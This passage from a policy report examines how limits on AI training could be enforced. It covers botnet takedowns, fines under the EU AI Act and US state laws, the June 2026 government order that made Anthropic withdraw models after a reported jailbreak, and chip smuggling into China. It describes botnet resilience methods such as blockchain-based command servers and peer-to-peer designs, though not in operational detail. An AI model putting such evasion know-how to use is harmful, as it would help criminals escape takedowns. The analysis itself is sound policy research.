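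The closest thing to an AI botnet is an advertisement on a criminal forum, described by Morag (2026) in *Mycelium Framework*. It offers software that would sort hijacked machines by their graphics chips, AI models and stolen accounts, and give them suitable work. The seller provided no code and no proof that the software works. Morag finds most of its parts technically credible because earlier malware had them, but his employer sells monitoring of such forums. The advertised AI work is running existing models, for example to write fraudulent messages. Each machine can do that alone, so this work avoids the problems that make training on a botnet slow. No botnet is publicly known to have trained a large model.

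Guards and inspectors at the draft treaty's monitored sites would be more likely to notice an intruder, but the treaty would let a single server with eight H100s stay outside those sites. Such servers would become more attractive to thieves if people could no longer buy AI chips freely.

### Why mining pays better than training

Botnets have run computations for months at a time when their operators had a reason to. In January 2018 the security company Proofpoint described Smominru, a botnet of about 526,000 Windows machines that mined the cryptocurrency Monero. It mined about 24 Monero a day, then worth about $8,500.

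Cryptocurrency mining suits a botnet because each machine can try guesses independently, and when one switches off, the operator loses only that machine's work. AI training needs constant coordination between machines, so the success of mining botnets is weak evidence that a training botnet would work.

Smominru's income also suggests that a criminal would do better to mine cryptocurrency and rent chips with the proceeds than to train on hijacked PCs. At $2 an hour per chip, $8,500 a day would rent about 177 H100s around the clock, with a combined output of 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The million-PC botnet would achieve only about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s after its losses, so mining with half as many machines would fund about six times as much training. The gap is wide, though mining may pay less now than it did in 2018, and a cloud company would want to know who the customer was.

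### How authorities cut off a botnet

A takedown is a police, court or company action that cuts a botnet's operators off from the infected machines. Most botnets have command servers, which the machines contact regularly for instructions. The authorities can seize the servers or the domain names that lead to them. They can also redirect the machines to a sinkhole, a server run by the authorities that gives no harmful instructions.

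To remove the malware, the authorities still have to make the infected machines delete it, which means changing software on computers without their owners' consent. In the United States, the FBI gets a search warrant first. A 2016 change to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets a single judge authorise remote searches of hijacked computers in five or more judicial districts. Before that, investigators might have needed a warrant in every district with a victim, which was impractical for a botnet spread across the country.

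The Justice Department used this kind of authority in November 2026 against Gootloader, malware that had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. The FBI and its partners removed it from more than 100 servers and seized American domain names, according to the US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, worked with internet providers to find and warn the owners of the other infected systems.

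A warrant from an American judge has no force in other countries, so most large takedowns involve several police forces. Private companies take part in nearly all large takedowns and sometimes lead them. In November 2026 Google and other companies dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes that had left the factory with malware installed, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026).

These powers would already cover a training botnet, because taking over other people's computers is a crime whatever the operator does with them. The authorities would not need to prove that the machines were training a model, or how large the model was. That proof may be the hardest part of a case against a private group that uses its own chips.

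### Retadup, Emotet and Qakbot

Retadup resembles a training botnet more than most botnets do, because its operators used its computing power mainly to mine Monero. It infected Windows computers, mostly in Latin America. Researchers at the antivirus company Avast found that most of its command servers were in France and that, because of a flaw in its software, a server could send a certain reply that made the malware disable itself. They took these findings to the French gendarmerie, which got a prosecutor's approval to act on them.

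The gendarmes had to prepare in secret because the operators, if warned, could have used their last hours of control to send ransomware to every victim. On July 2, 2019, the gendarmes replaced the command server with one that sent the disabling reply to each infected computer that checked in. By late August, the new server had cleaned more than 850,000 computers without their owners doing anything. The FBI dealt with a smaller part of the system in the United States. The police announced no arrests at the time, but Retadup is not known to have come back.

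Most of these were ordinary PCs. If their processors were rated at 10^11 FLOP/s each and the operators got 10 percent of that, the whole botnet would have done the work of about 21 H100s.

Emotet was larger and more professionally run. Its operators sold access to infected computers to other criminals, who often used it to install ransomware. American prosecutors counted 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021. In January 2021 the police of eight countries, including Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Ukraine, took over several hundred servers under their national laws. They then used Emotet's update system to send victims a replacement file, which cut off the operators and made the malware connect to police servers.

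The replacement file also deleted Emotet on April 25, three months later. The delay gave investigators time to collect evidence and owners time to look for other malware. Ukrainian police arrested two people. Emotet reappeared in November 2021, about ten months after the takedown, when another criminal network began installing the malware on computers it already controlled. The police had cleaned the machines, but at least some of the people, code and business contacts behind Emotet remained.

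The FBI used a similar method against Qakbot in August 2023. Qakbot had infected more than 700,000 computers, and the United States acted with France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Romania and Latvia, according to the US Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. The FBI redirected the botnet's traffic through its own servers and used them to make the infected computers download an uninstaller, according to KEYT. The operation covered only what Qakbot's operators had installed and left other malware in place.

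The authorities also seized $8.6 million in cryptocurrency but made no arrests. In December 2023, less than four months later, Microsoft saw criminals sending out Qakbot again. In 2025, the US Department of Justice indicted the alleged leader, Rustam Gallyamov of Moscow, accusing him of using other methods to supply malware to ransomware gangs after losing the botnet. It also moved to confiscate more than $24 million in digital assets. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so he may never stand trial.

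### Aisuru, Kimwolf and their rivals

The four botnets in the March 2026 case sold DDoS attacks, which flood a target with so much traffic that it stops working. Some attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, a record. Aisuru appeared in late 2024, and its operators used it to start Kimwolf in October 2025. Kimwolf could infect devices that a home network normally protects from outside access, and rivals soon copied its methods, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026).

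Several people weakened Kimwolf before the police acted. In January the security company Synthient published the flaw Kimwolf was using to spread, and in February KrebsOnSecurity named a Canadian as one of its main operators. On March 19 American investigators executed seizure warrants against domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure, while Canadian and German police acted against suspects. Nearly two dozen companies helped. The Justice Department's announcement does not mention removing malware from the devices.

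Canadian police searched the suspect's home in Ottawa on the day of the seizures and arrested him two months later. He is 23 and faces up to ten years in an American prison if Canada extradites him and a court convicts him, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). The agent in charge found he had used the same internet addresses for accounts in his own name and accounts that ran the botnet. KrebsOnSecurity's sources said the other main suspect was a 15-year-old in Germany.

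The botnets came back quickly. Six days after the seizures, Chinese researchers captured a sample of JackSkid that found its command servers through a name on the Ethereum blockchain, according to The Hacker News' *Dysphoria IoT Botnet Adds Blockchain C2 and Victim Relays After JackSkid Disruption* (2026). No company controls the blockchain record, so a court can't order one to hand it over as it could with an ordinary domain name. By July the researchers estimated that JackSkid's successor had more than 200,000 devices, although nobody has reproduced that count. CyberScoop found signs in court records that Kimwolf was also running again by May.

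This fast recovery is unsurprising because most of the devices were still infected or still had the same weaknesses. Many cheap cameras and TV boxes never receive a security update, so someone else can take them over even if the original operator goes to prison.

It is now normal for police to act against the same target more than once. In June 2026, a series of police operations called Endgame hit StealC, a program that steals passwords, according to *27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered* (Fadilpašić, 2026). *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) reports that nine countries and Europol had to dismantle StealC's infrastructure again less than five months later.

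### A botnet with no central server

Some botnets are peer-to-peer: the infected machines pass instructions to one another, so there is no command server to seize. Volunteer training networks such as those of Prime Intellect and Nous Research are moving towards a similar design, which makes the takedown of Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet, a useful precedent.

The Sality botnet appeared in 2003 and infected up to a million machines at its peak. Europol had supported work against it since 2017, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). The American security company CrowdStrike and the authorities of four countries cut it off on August 31, 2026.

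CrowdStrike attacked the list of contacts kept by every machine in the Sality botnet. These contacts were other infected machines reachable directly from the internet, and each machine checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online. According to Help Net Security's *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet's 23-year run* (2026), CrowdStrike used this check to invalidate the real contacts and substitute its own machines. It couldn't reach computers behind firewalls, so it waited for those computers to contact it. Once a machine's list contained only CrowdStrike's addresses, the operator could no longer send it anything through the botnet. The police closed the operator's last route to the machines by seizing the domains from which they downloaded new malware.

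The operation isolated the more than 15,000 machines still in the Sality botnet but did not clean them, and Shadowserver is helping to find and warn their owners. The suspected operators are Russian, and the US Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* mentions no arrests. Martin (2026) reports in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* that CrowdStrike's Tillmann Werner called the operation the most complex botnet takedown the company had carried out.

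A training network without a central server would also need a way for its members to find one another, which investigators might be able to attack. But the work against Sality required years of studying software that changed slowly. A new network would finish training long before such a study was complete, unless it copied a design that investigators already understood.

### Operators with a government behind them

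China-linked groups run botnets mainly to hide where their attacks come from, and the operators have little to fear from American courts. One such botnet, Raptor Train, ran for more than four years before the FBI disrupted it in September 2024, according to Lawfare. The Justice Department said the botnet included more than 200,000 devices at the time and attributed it to Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company with government contracts.

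The takedown did not put the company out of business. Attackers were still using another of its hacking tools in March 2026, and the FBI seized seven more domains that October, according to Help Net Security's *FBI disrupts Flax Typhoon hacking tools used in global cyberattacks* (2026). Another botnet, JDY, survived the FBI's early 2024 action against the larger network it belonged to. It has since grown from 650 devices to more than 1,500, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese state-linked botnet has grown to 1,500 hacked routers*.

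In the summer of 2026, four servers of a relay network called LapDogs went offline after Cisco's security researchers named them. The network was running on new servers within a month. Two researchers at Dakota State University found it again because the operators had reused a file name, according to Help Net Security's *Twice-exposed Chinese proxy network resurfaces and leaves familiar clues behind* (2026). They watched the new servers for about a month and then reported them to the FBI. Such mistakes make operators easier to find again, even when they are beyond the reach of the police.

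Authorities can also remove malware from victims' machines without the operators' cooperation. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the FBI and its foreign partners deleted malware called PlugX from thousands of computers, even though the Chinese government had paid the group that developed it.

A government has little reason to train an AI model on hijacked routers or PCs, since it can buy chips or take them from its own companies. The bigger worry is a criminal or private group that a government protects.

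### What a takedown would do to a training run

The table covers six botnets for which there is some evidence of what happened afterwards.

| Botnet | Malware removed from victims' machines | Operators | Known return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retadup (2019) | Yes | No arrests announced at the time | None known |
| Emotet (2021) | Yes, after three months | Two arrests in Ukraine | After ten months |
| Qakbot (2023) | Yes | Alleged leader charged in 2025 | In less than four months |
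| JackSkid (2026) | None announced | Police action against suspects | After six days |
| Kimwolf (2026) | None announced | One arrest, two months later | Within two months |
| Sality (2026) | No, but the machines were isolated | No arrests announced | None known |

Operators seem to need longer to recover when the authorities remove the malware, because they have to infect new machines. Six cases are too few to prove this, and the botnets differed in other ways. JackSkid and Kimwolf, for instance, used devices that are unusually easy to infect again.

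A training run would take much longer if the botnet needed ten months to recover from each takedown rather than six days. The million-PC botnet would need about 1,000 days of work to perform 10^24 FLOP. If the authorities cut it off after every 200 of those days, they would interrupt the run four times. Recovering in six days each time would add 24 days in total, while recovering in ten months would add about 1,200 days and more than double the length of the run. Both cases assume that the botnet returns at full size, which favors the operators.

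A takedown would not erase the training already done. The 74-billion-parameter model takes up about 150 gigabytes, and everything needed to resume training would fit on a 2-terabyte disk. An operator with a recent copy could continue on another botnet or sell the copy to someone with better chips. Investigators should therefore try to seize the servers holding the saved copies at the same time as they cut off the machines. Even then, they could rarely be sure that no other copy existed.

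A training botnet would be easier to investigate in some ways than other botnets. Investigators could deliberately infect a test computer and watch what the operator makes it do, which would show them the training software and part of the model. Training would also require moving huge amounts of data for months, whereas a DDoS botnet needs only short commands, so internet providers would see unusual uploads from thousands of homes. Some owners would probably also complain about fan noise.

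The authorities have usually been slow, though. Kimwolf was one of the faster cases, and it ran for about five months before the seizures, even though it was launching record attacks on targets that included the US military's network. Raptor Train lasted more than four years, and Sality lasted 23 years. The mining botnet on AI servers began in April 2026, researchers noticed it in June, and it was still running when they published their findings in October. A 100-day training run on good AI servers would have finished before any of these botnets was stopped.

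Speed matters less against hijacked PCs, because they would need years to reach even the lowest proposed limit. An authority worried about botnets should give priority to AI servers, and owners can do much to protect these servers. They can install security updates, keep programs such as Ray off the open internet and watch for chips that are busy when no authorized job is running. The treaty's inspectors could check these precautions at monitored sites, but the security of smaller servers would depend on their owners.

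Prison sentences would probably deter few botnet operators. Some live in Russia or China, and others are teenagers or young men who seem to have thought little about being caught. Few operators would know how to train a large model over unreliable home connections, and even specialist companies have trained only small models this way.

Botnet operators' money may be more dangerous than the machines they control. The $24 million that prosecutors want to confiscate from Qakbot's alleged leader is almost four times the price of Rahman's seven-node network, which could match the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. A criminal with that much money and an interest in AI would do better to buy chips through a front company than to train on a botnet. Taking down the botnet would not stop that training, so the police would need records of who buys AI chips.

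## Companies: fines and orders under AI laws

A large AI company has offices, bank accounts and publicly known executives, so a government doesn't have to search for it as police would for a botnet operator. Several governments already have laws for companies that train large models. These laws require companies to assess dangers, take precautions and disclose information, and set penalties for those that don't, but none limits the size of a training run. The penalties are the best available guide to how a government could punish a company that broke a training limit.

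### What the laws require

The EU AI Act places duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes the model poses a "systemic risk". The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause development at the same threshold, while the EU Act only adds these duties.

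The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the highest fine at 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading information, refuses access to a model for evaluation or ignores a request for safety measures. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, these requests can go as far as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

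The Commission has only been able to impose these fines since August 2026. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A fine in the first few months would therefore have been surprising. At the end of July, the Commission opened a channel through which businesses that build products on these models can report their suppliers (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). These businesses depend on information from the model's developer and may notice early when it is missing or wrong.

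American states have set a higher threshold and much lower fines.

| Law | Main duties apply above | Highest fine | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |

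SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who reveal dangers. The RAISE Act is similar. Illinois' SB 315 also imposes safety and disclosure duties rather than a ban.

European law has another gap as a way to limit training. The AI Act covers models that companies offer on the EU market and exempts research and development before that. A company could train a very large model on another continent, use it only for its own research and stay largely outside the Act. A training limit would have to apply from the first day of the training run, wherever the company planned to use the model.

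### The size of fine that would deter

Punishment deters a company only if the chance of punishment multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. Take a company with a turnover of $20 billion that expects to gain $5 billion from a violation and has an even chance of being caught. Under the EU's formula:

- Highest fine: 3% × $20 billion = $600 million
- Expected fine: 0.5 × $600 million = $300 million
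- Fine needed to deter: more than $5 billion ÷ 0.5 = $10 billion

The highest fine, $600 million, is about a seventeenth of the $10 billion needed. Even certain punishment would not deter this company, since it would pay $600 million and keep $5 billion. To reach $10 billion under SB 53, California would have to prove 10,000 separate violations and win the maximum fine for each.

Legislators could raise the percentage, but a $10 billion fine would be half of this company's turnover. The AI Act requires fines to be proportionate as well as dissuasive, and a court might well reduce one that threatened to bankrupt the company.

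Turnover is also a poor measure of what an AI company stands to gain. If this company's turnover grew fourfold to $80 billion in the year of the violation, the Commission would still base the fine on the previous year's turnover, so the maximum would be 0.75 percent of current turnover. A new company with $2 billion from investors and no sales would face a fine of at most €15 million, although it might be the most tempted to risk a violation.

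Fines work much better if the authority can also take away the gain. If a company that is caught loses the whole benefit of the violation, it profits only when it escapes, and the condition becomes

p × F > (1 − p) × G

where p is the chance of punishment, F the fine and G the gain. With an even chance of being caught, the necessary fine falls from $10 billion to $5 billion. If the chance rises to 90 percent, a fine of $556 million is enough, which is within the EU's present maximum. Without removing the gain, the authority would still need a fine of nearly $5.6 billion. A law with ordinary fines could therefore deter a large company, provided that inspectors catch almost every violation and stop the company from profiting afterwards.

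### Remedies other than fines

Governments have several ways to take away the gain or to punish people directly.

| Remedy | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Order to stop training or selling | The company loses the benefit of the run, and possibly its revenue | Inspectors must check that training has really stopped |
| Loss of chips or cloud service | The run stops even if the company refuses to cooperate | The company may own its chips and buildings |
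| Deletion of the model | The company can no longer use or sell it | Copies may survive, and the engineers remember the methods |
| Personal liability | Executives can't pass the penalty on to shareholders | Prosecutors have to prove who knew what |

The cost of a stop order isn't fixed, because the order lasts until the company complies. The company in the example earns about $55 million a day, so if an order stopped all its sales, the lost revenue would exceed the highest EU fine after 11 days and reach about $10 billion after six months. The true loss would be smaller, because the company would save some running costs. But managers can't simply budget for the order as a cost of doing business.

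If a company refused to stop a training run, a government could give orders to its suppliers instead. Many AI companies rent computing power from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A cloud company would gain much less than its customer from the forbidden model and would have its own business to protect, so it would probably obey first.

Regulators have already ordered smaller companies to delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app maker, to delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures. Deleting a large language model would cost its owner mostly in lost sales. Meta reported using 30.84 million H100-hours to train Llama 3.1-405B. Renting that much chip time at $2 an hour per chip would cost only about $62 million, and a company that still had its chips and data could repeat the run in about three months. To prevent retraining, regulators would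 need to combine deletion with a lasting stop order.

A manager who would risk $600 million of shareholders' money for a $5 billion gain may still refuse to risk prison. The Sanders–Casar bill's prison terms of up to 20 years would therefore frighten executives more than most corporate fines. Prosecutors would still have to show that an executive knew about the training run, which is easier if the law requires a named person to sign for every large one.

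### How fast Anthropic obeyed an order

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, a rare test of how quickly a large AI company obeys. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both came from the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for defending computer systems.

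On the evening of June 11, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next day, Friday, from sources on both sides. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, but failed. At 1 p.m. Eastern Time, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not do so by the deadline.

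The Commerce Department then sent a binding order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred every foreign national from both models, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

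Anthropic obeyed the order but publicly called it a misunderstanding. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had put its product ahead of safety. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws. It later tested eight other models, some much weaker, and found that all could produce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but a security specialist who was shown the report by Anthropic also told Axios that the government had overreacted.

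The legal basis was uncertain as well. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement on a company immediately and without public consultation. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China but never to control access to an AI model. It is unclear whether a foreigner who uses a model on an American server is receiving an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

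Anthropic could have gone to court, where it was already fighting the Pentagon over a separate decision to label it a supply-chain risk. But people who break export law can go to prison, and Anthropic had a lot to lose commercially. It had confidentially filed to list its shares that month, after investors valued it at $965 billion. A 1 percent fall in that value would have cost its owners $9.7 billion, close to the $10 billion fine in the earlier example. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) notes that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide use of their best models. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) adds that the company relied on federal contracts and that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the listing.

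The government lifted the order on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. By then the government had gotten the company, without fining it, to train a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It had also obtained a promise of earlier access to powerful new models, and of staff and computing power to help test them.

This is one case, and compliance with the order was easy to check. Anyone with an account could see that Fable had disappeared, whereas outsiders can't see whether a company has stopped a training run. The order also let Anthropic keep the finished model. A training limit would have to apply to the company before it had the model, and inspectors would have to examine the chips to confirm that it had obeyed.

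The R Street Institute, an American think tank that opposed the order, argues that export controls work only where officials can track physical goods. This is a reasonable objection to controlling software, which people can copy, but it is weaker against a training limit, because large training runs need physical chips and buildings.

The order's suddenness is a greater problem for deterrence, because a company can obey a rule in advance only if it knows what the rule is. Anthropic had told the government about Fable's release several times beforehand, and according to Axios's source at the company, nobody objected. The letter gave no details of the danger, and officials reportedly did not plan to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Rozenshtein argues that if the government is going to switch models on and off, Congress should set standards and a proper process. Anthropic itself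 says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through such a process. It would be difficult to keep that process as fast as the June order, but a regulator that takes a year to reach its findings can't stop a three-month training run.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It calls for strong internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but it includes no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026).

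The accord's wording is also weak. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States compares the accord with the agreements his team negotiated, which by law had to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies say only that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, though they say they "will" meet regularly to set standards.

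A higher chance of being caught doesn't increase the expected punishment if the penalty is zero. Representative Ro Khanna wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. That would help officials discover a breach, but they would still need a separate law to punish it.

The June order may give the accord some force that its text lacks. Ten days before that order, Trump had signed an executive order that made government testing of new models voluntary, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. Officials imposed binding controls anyway when they became alarmed about Fable. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime" because companies would not dare to cross the White House. The six signatories may therefore keep their promises for fear of another letter. But the threat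 depends on the administration's mood and the legal theory behind the letter, neither of which a company planning a two-year project can predict.

### How far companies can be deterred

Large companies are probably the easiest evaders to deter, as long as their own government wants to enforce the limit. Courts can seize their assets, and they depend on investors, customers and suppliers who can withdraw. They also struggle to keep secrets. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, raised the alarm over Fable, and at least five other companies called officials about it. A company that secretly trained a forbidden model would have to hide it from partners like these and from its own staff, so it should be much more likely to be discovered than two friends with 32 chips.

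However, companies can weaken a law before they have to obey it. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million, rising to $30 million for repeated violations. After the industry objected, the final version lowered these to $1 million and $3 million. Even the original fines would not have deterred a company that expected to gain $5 billion. Companies can also lobby for a higher training limit, exemptions or a smaller inspectorate, any of which may be cheaper than breaking the law.

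A company would find it hard to avoid AI laws by relocating. The EU's rules apply to any model on its market, wherever the company is based, so moving would help only a company willing to give up European customers. An American company would also have to take its researchers, chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) abroad. The Biden administration briefly put weights under export control, and Trump rescinded the rule. But Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export law, so the government might be able to stop a company from moving them. The company would also have difficulty replacing its chips and hiding a new data centre.

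Individual researchers can move much more easily. According to Kahn, the AI critic Gary Marcus warned that the June order would encourage Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China. An order that bars foreign employees from their own work may therefore strengthen a project outside the treaty. A training limit could avoid this by treating all staff alike.

A race between companies is the most serious threat to deterrence. If a company believes that the first superintelligence is worth $100 billion to it, and it has an even chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $200 billion to deter it. That is ten times the example company's turnover, and no court could collect it. A company may also break the limit because it expects a competitor to do so and fears being left behind. Reliable enforcement against every company would reduce that fear. The June order did not provide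 this, because it restricted only one company while its competitors continued to sell their models.

A government may also want a domestic company to reach superintelligence first. If so, it may leave the limit unenforced or quietly grant an exemption, and the company's chance of punishment at home falls to almost zero. Foreign governments could still ban the company's products and block chip sales to it, but they could not inspect its data centres or arrest its executives in its home country.

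## Chip export controls: smuggling, prosecutions and informants

The United States has tried since 2022 to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Nobody has enforced a training limit yet, so these export controls are the closest existing test of whether an authority can police access to training hardware. The test is imperfect because the controls restrict where chips go but not what their owners train. American officials also enforce them without the Chinese government's help, which a treaty would at least promise.

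### What the rules forbid in late 2026

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the tightened rules. Commerce restricted the H20 in April 2025 but reversed that decision in July.

Commerce loosened the rules again in January 2026, agreeing to consider applications to sell China the H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Exporters may send China at most half as many chips as they ship to American customers, and a third party must first test the chips in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). By May, officials had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, but their records list them as "Approved, not shipped", according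 to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

China then held up the shipments because it wants its technology companies to buy Chinese chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China but did not explain why.

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries, which was generally legal. On November 16 the Commerce Department moved to limit this. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to supply any data centre that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Linked data centres count together. Exporters also need licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia,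 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

The 750-chip threshold suits a high training limit much better than a low one. By the draft treaty's figures, 750 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 16 days but would need 43 years for 10^27.

Congress may soon tighten the rules further. The annual defence package now includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It also includes the Match Act, which would restrict chipmaking tools, and the Chip Security Act with its location checks. Eastland reports that Nvidia has decided to require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can show government auditors where Nvidia's chips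 are.

### How many chips smugglers moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) contains the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China. It puts the total at about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined the results of two methods to reach this estimate.

The first method begins with chips that left legitimate supply chains. Prosecutors and journalists had alleged the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025. Some of the allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China, but other smuggling must have escaped notice. Epoch AI's central guess is that about a quarter of all diversion had come to light. If half of the alleged chips arrived, a simplified version of the calculation is

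282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 564,000

Epoch AI's simulation, which varies each of these inputs, gives a median of 530,000. The result depends most on the share that comes to light. The simplified estimate rises to 1.4 million if that share is 10 percent and falls to 176,000 if it is 80 percent.

Epoch AI's second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Sellers have to advertise for customers, so reporters could find them. In 2024 American newspapers counted between 70 and 100 sellers, one of whom said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. This method gives an estimate of about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

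The two other public estimates come from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS (2025) | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

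The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figure to another year, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. CNAS drew some of its data from 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, and its researchers called those data patchy and probably unreliable.

Two unproven cases account for almost 90 percent of the chips in Epoch AI's list of allegations. One involves servers made by the American company Supermicro, and the other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that American officials have investigated Megaspeed since 2024 and that the company says it follows the law.

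Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the difference may come from ordinary servers or bad record-keeping, but it now seems unlikely that only a few tens of thousands of chips were smuggled. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, also found diverted chips in six months of government records and considers its count almost certainly too low.

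### How far the smuggled chips would go

Epoch AI's central estimate of the computing power smuggled into China over two years is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's. China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports or domestic production. American officials approved 879,000 chips for China in six months, more than the central estimate for smuggling. Licensing policy could therefore affect China's supply more than smuggling does, at least if Beijing lets the chips in.

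A leak of 3 percent is large compared with what a training run needs:

| Training run | H100s needed | Share of 660,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP on Rahman's two small sites | 32 | 0.005% |
| Llama 3.1-405B in 90 days | 12,000 | 2% |
| 10^26 FLOP on Rahman's 4,706 small sites | 75,000 | 11% |
| 10^27 FLOP at one site in 90 days | 130,000 | 20% |

Even 290,000 chips, the low end of Epoch AI's range, would be enough for two simultaneous training runs of 10^27 FLOP. But many separate buyers own these chips, and a company that bought 300 of them can't train a frontier model. Whether a training limit works depends on how many chips one evader can gather, which none of the three estimates measures.

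### Fines on large companies

In February 2026 the Commerce Department announced a $252 million civil penalty against Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines. According to Fortune (2026), the company had illegally shipped $126 million of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. For a transaction this large, American law caps the penalty at twice the transaction's value, so the fine was at or near the maximum.

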